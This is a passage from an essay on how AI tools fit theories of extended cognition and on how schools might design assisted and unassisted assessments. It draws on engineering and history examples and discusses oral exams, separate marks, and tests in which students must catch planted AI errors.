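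Some knowledge is necessary for learning more. Heersmink and Knight accept that the Danish students must already know which formulae or historical figures to look for. Even Perkins makes an exception for what he calls higher-order knowledge, meaning a subject's problem-solving strategies and its standards of explanation and evidence. He thinks this belongs in the person's head because people use it constantly when they work on hard problems, it changes little, there isn't much of it to remember, and they need it when their tools are out of reach.

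The last of these reasons is weaker now that people can use a chatbot on their phones almost anywhere. The first is still strong, because a student who doesn't know what good evidence looks like is unlikely to ask an AI whether the evidence is good.

The remaining argument is that education should develop the student's own understanding, whatever her tools can do. To assess it, we need to know when a success counts as hers.

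### When success is the student's own

Virtue epistemology is a group of theories that explain a person's knowledge by their abilities and intellectual character. On these theories, a correct answer is a student's own achievement if it is due in significant part to her use of her abilities. Lucky guesses and answers copied from a neighbour don't qualify.

In *Virtue Epistemology, Extended Cognition, and the Epistemology of Education*, the philosopher Duncan Pritchard argues that this approach does not require those abilities to be inside the body. He describes a student who learns basic arithmetic and then learns to do harder sums on a device that she will nearly always have with her. Her teacher's support is like scaffolding, which builders take down when a bridge is finished, but the device is part of the bridge and stays. If she has properly integrated the device with her other abilities,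 her correct answers are still her own.

Pritchard concludes that schools should test students without technology if the goal is unaided ability, and that a test with technology may be best if the goal is extended ability. His argument leaves the choice of goal to schools.

It is harder to credit a student for work done with a chatbot than for work done with a calculator. A calculator user has to decide which calculation to do, but a student who pastes an exam question into a chatbot lets it choose the method as well. *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition* warns that generative AI could leave learners with no credit, but also describes uses that keep them active, such as getting feedback.

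Cassinadri doubts that the idea of extended cognition can settle such cases. Philosophers disagree about when a tool extends the mind, so a teacher can't check whether a particular student meets the conditions, and Pritchard himself accepts that real cases may be rare. A tool may also extend one ability while preventing another from developing. Cassinadri suggests that teachers ask which ability the tool replaces, whether replacing it matters in that setting, and whether the student gains something more valuable in return. A school might ban calculators while children learn simple sums, then give older students credit in a physics exam for recognising that a calculator is more reliable than mental arithmetic.

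Teachers can use these questions, but they still have to decide which abilities are worth keeping. Pritchard (2018), in *Neuromedia and the Epistemology of Education*, gives an example of how the answer can change. Until 1971, British money had 12 pence to the shilling and 20 shillings to the pound, and shoppers had no pocket calculators, so schools had a practical reason to teach difficult mental arithmetic. Decimal coins and electronic tills have removed much of that reason. Pritchard sees nothing intellectually wrong with letting an ability fade once it stops being useful. On this point he agrees with the challenge to unassisted exams, because a lower score in mental arithmetic need not be a loss.

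He makes an exception for intellectual virtues such as open-mindedness and conscientiousness, which he thinks nobody can hand over to a machine. He imagines a technology so integrated with the brain that answers come to mind like memories. Someone who had it could know how many moons Saturn has without ever learning it. But a student who knows that a mathematical principle is true because an expert told her doesn't understand it until she grasps why it is true. *Extended Cognition and the AI Challenge to Higher Education*, a 2026 conference paper, applies the same argument to current AI. It predicts that students will find using AI as natural as using their own memory, and argues that AI still can't replace intellectual character.

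The boundary may be less sharp than Pritchard thinks. Heersmink and Knight mention programs that take over some of the work of paying attention by blocking distracting websites, although, like him, they doubt that technology could become part of a character trait. Even if Pritchard is right, his view favours testing understanding, which doesn't always require taking tools away. An open-book exam can test understanding by having students explain something new, whereas a closed-book exam on dates mostly tests recall.

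Some philosophers have argued that the extended view is also fairer to students with learning disabilities. Cassinadri and Fasoli (2023), in *Rejecting the extended cognition moral narrative*, discuss the case of Dana, who can plan her work only with a graphic organiser, a tool for laying out ideas. The argument is that if Dana's mind stops at her skull, the organiser did part of the work and she seems less capable than her classmates. Cassinadri and Fasoli reject this, partly because it ignores the credit people deserve for using a tool well. Wherever a school thinks Dana's mind ends, it can let her use the organiser in any exam that isn't meant to test planning without one.

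### A calculator in engineering and an essay in history

Suppose an engineering student has to work out how strongly an evenly spread load tends to bend a beam supported at each end. The largest bending moment is *wL*²/8, where *w* is the load per metre and *L* is the beam's length. For 10 kilonewtons per metre and a 6-metre beam, this is 10 × 36 / 8 = 45 kilonewton-metres. Doing the arithmetic by hand would make her no better at designing beams, so she may as well use a calculator.

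But if she types 60 instead of 6, the calculator will show 4,500. To notice the mistake, she needs a rough idea of the right answer, or at least to know that the moment grows with the square of the length. An examiner could let her use the calculator for the first question and then ask, without it, what happens to the moment if the beam is twice as long (it becomes four times as large). An AI that also chooses the formula replaces more than arithmetic, because someone has to judge whether the formula suits this beam. If she will one day be responsible for a building, her teachers need to know that she can make that judgement herself.

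Suppose a history student has to explain why William of Normandy won the Battle of Hastings in 1066. Looking up a date is much like using a calculator, but an AI that writes the essay does what the course is meant to teach, which is how to build an argument from sources. For example, a student should be able to see why it matters that William of Poitiers, an important source who praises the duke, had been the duke's chaplain. The essay is worth assigning for what the student learns by writing it. In *The AI extended student mind*, a philosophy teacher reports that prospective students complained that banning ChatGPT made a hard education needlessly harder. The teacher replies that a certain kind of deliberate inefficiency makes education meaningful.

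The purpose would be different on a course for museum staff who write exhibit labels. Visitors need labels that are accurate and easy to read, so it makes sense to test the staff with the AI they will use at work and to check whether they catch its mistakes.

| Purpose | Engineering | History | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work | Multiplying numbers | Looking up dates | With the tool |
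| Judging results | Noticing an answer 100 times too large | Recognising a biased source | Without AI, or with AI output that contains errors |
| Understanding | Explaining why length matters so much | Explaining why William won | Without AI |
| Good work on the job | Designing a whole structure | Writing museum labels | With AI |

### Combining assisted and unassisted tests

Most courses have more than one of these purposes, so a school could give one mark for work with AI and another for work without it. It should report them separately, because an average can reward the wrong students. In the Turkish maths experiment, averaging the practice and exam scores would have given students with the unrestricted chatbot 34.5 and students without AI 30, even though the chatbot users did worse in the exam.

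An unassisted test is reliable only if someone supervises it, since students working alone can copy from a chatbot, as some seem to have done on the American maths placement test. An unassisted exam also doesn't guarantee that students will practise. The students in China sat one every month, and many of those who used AI still seem to have copied their homework.

Another approach is to mark how students work. Cassinadri recommends asking them to explain and justify how they used the AI, and believes this would make them do a good deal of thinking even if a chatbot did part of the task. That seems optimistic, since a chatbot can write the explanation too. He says researchers still need to test whether such assignments develop the abilities he has in mind.

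Teachers could read students' conversations with the AI instead, but the conversations are hard to judge. In the Middlebury experiment, a research assistant and an AI model read the same conversations and disagreed widely about how many students had only delegated work to ChatGPT. A student could lose marks just because a person read her messages rather than a model, or the reverse. She might also show her teacher one careful conversation and get the answers from another chatbot.

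Cassinadri also describes tests in which an AI gives students false information that they have to find and criticise. These tests come closer to measuring whether a student can stick to a correct answer when the AI disagrees. Good models now make few mistakes on school subjects, so examiners would have to plant the errors. Students who expect errors will probably check more carefully than they would at home, so their scores may overstate their usual care.

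In an oral exam, a teacher can ask a student why she trusted William of Poitiers, or what would happen if the beam were longer. In Christianity Today's *Chatbot Cheating in Ethics Class* (2025), a college teacher describes switching to an oral exam after finding that some students had used chatbots to write their midterms. We can't tell from one teacher's experience whether students learn more this way. Oral exams may underrate students who understand the subject but get nervous, and testing 80 students for 15 minutes each takes 20 hours. A teacher could instead question a random fifth of the class about their essays, which would take four hours and still give every student a reason to understand what she hands in.
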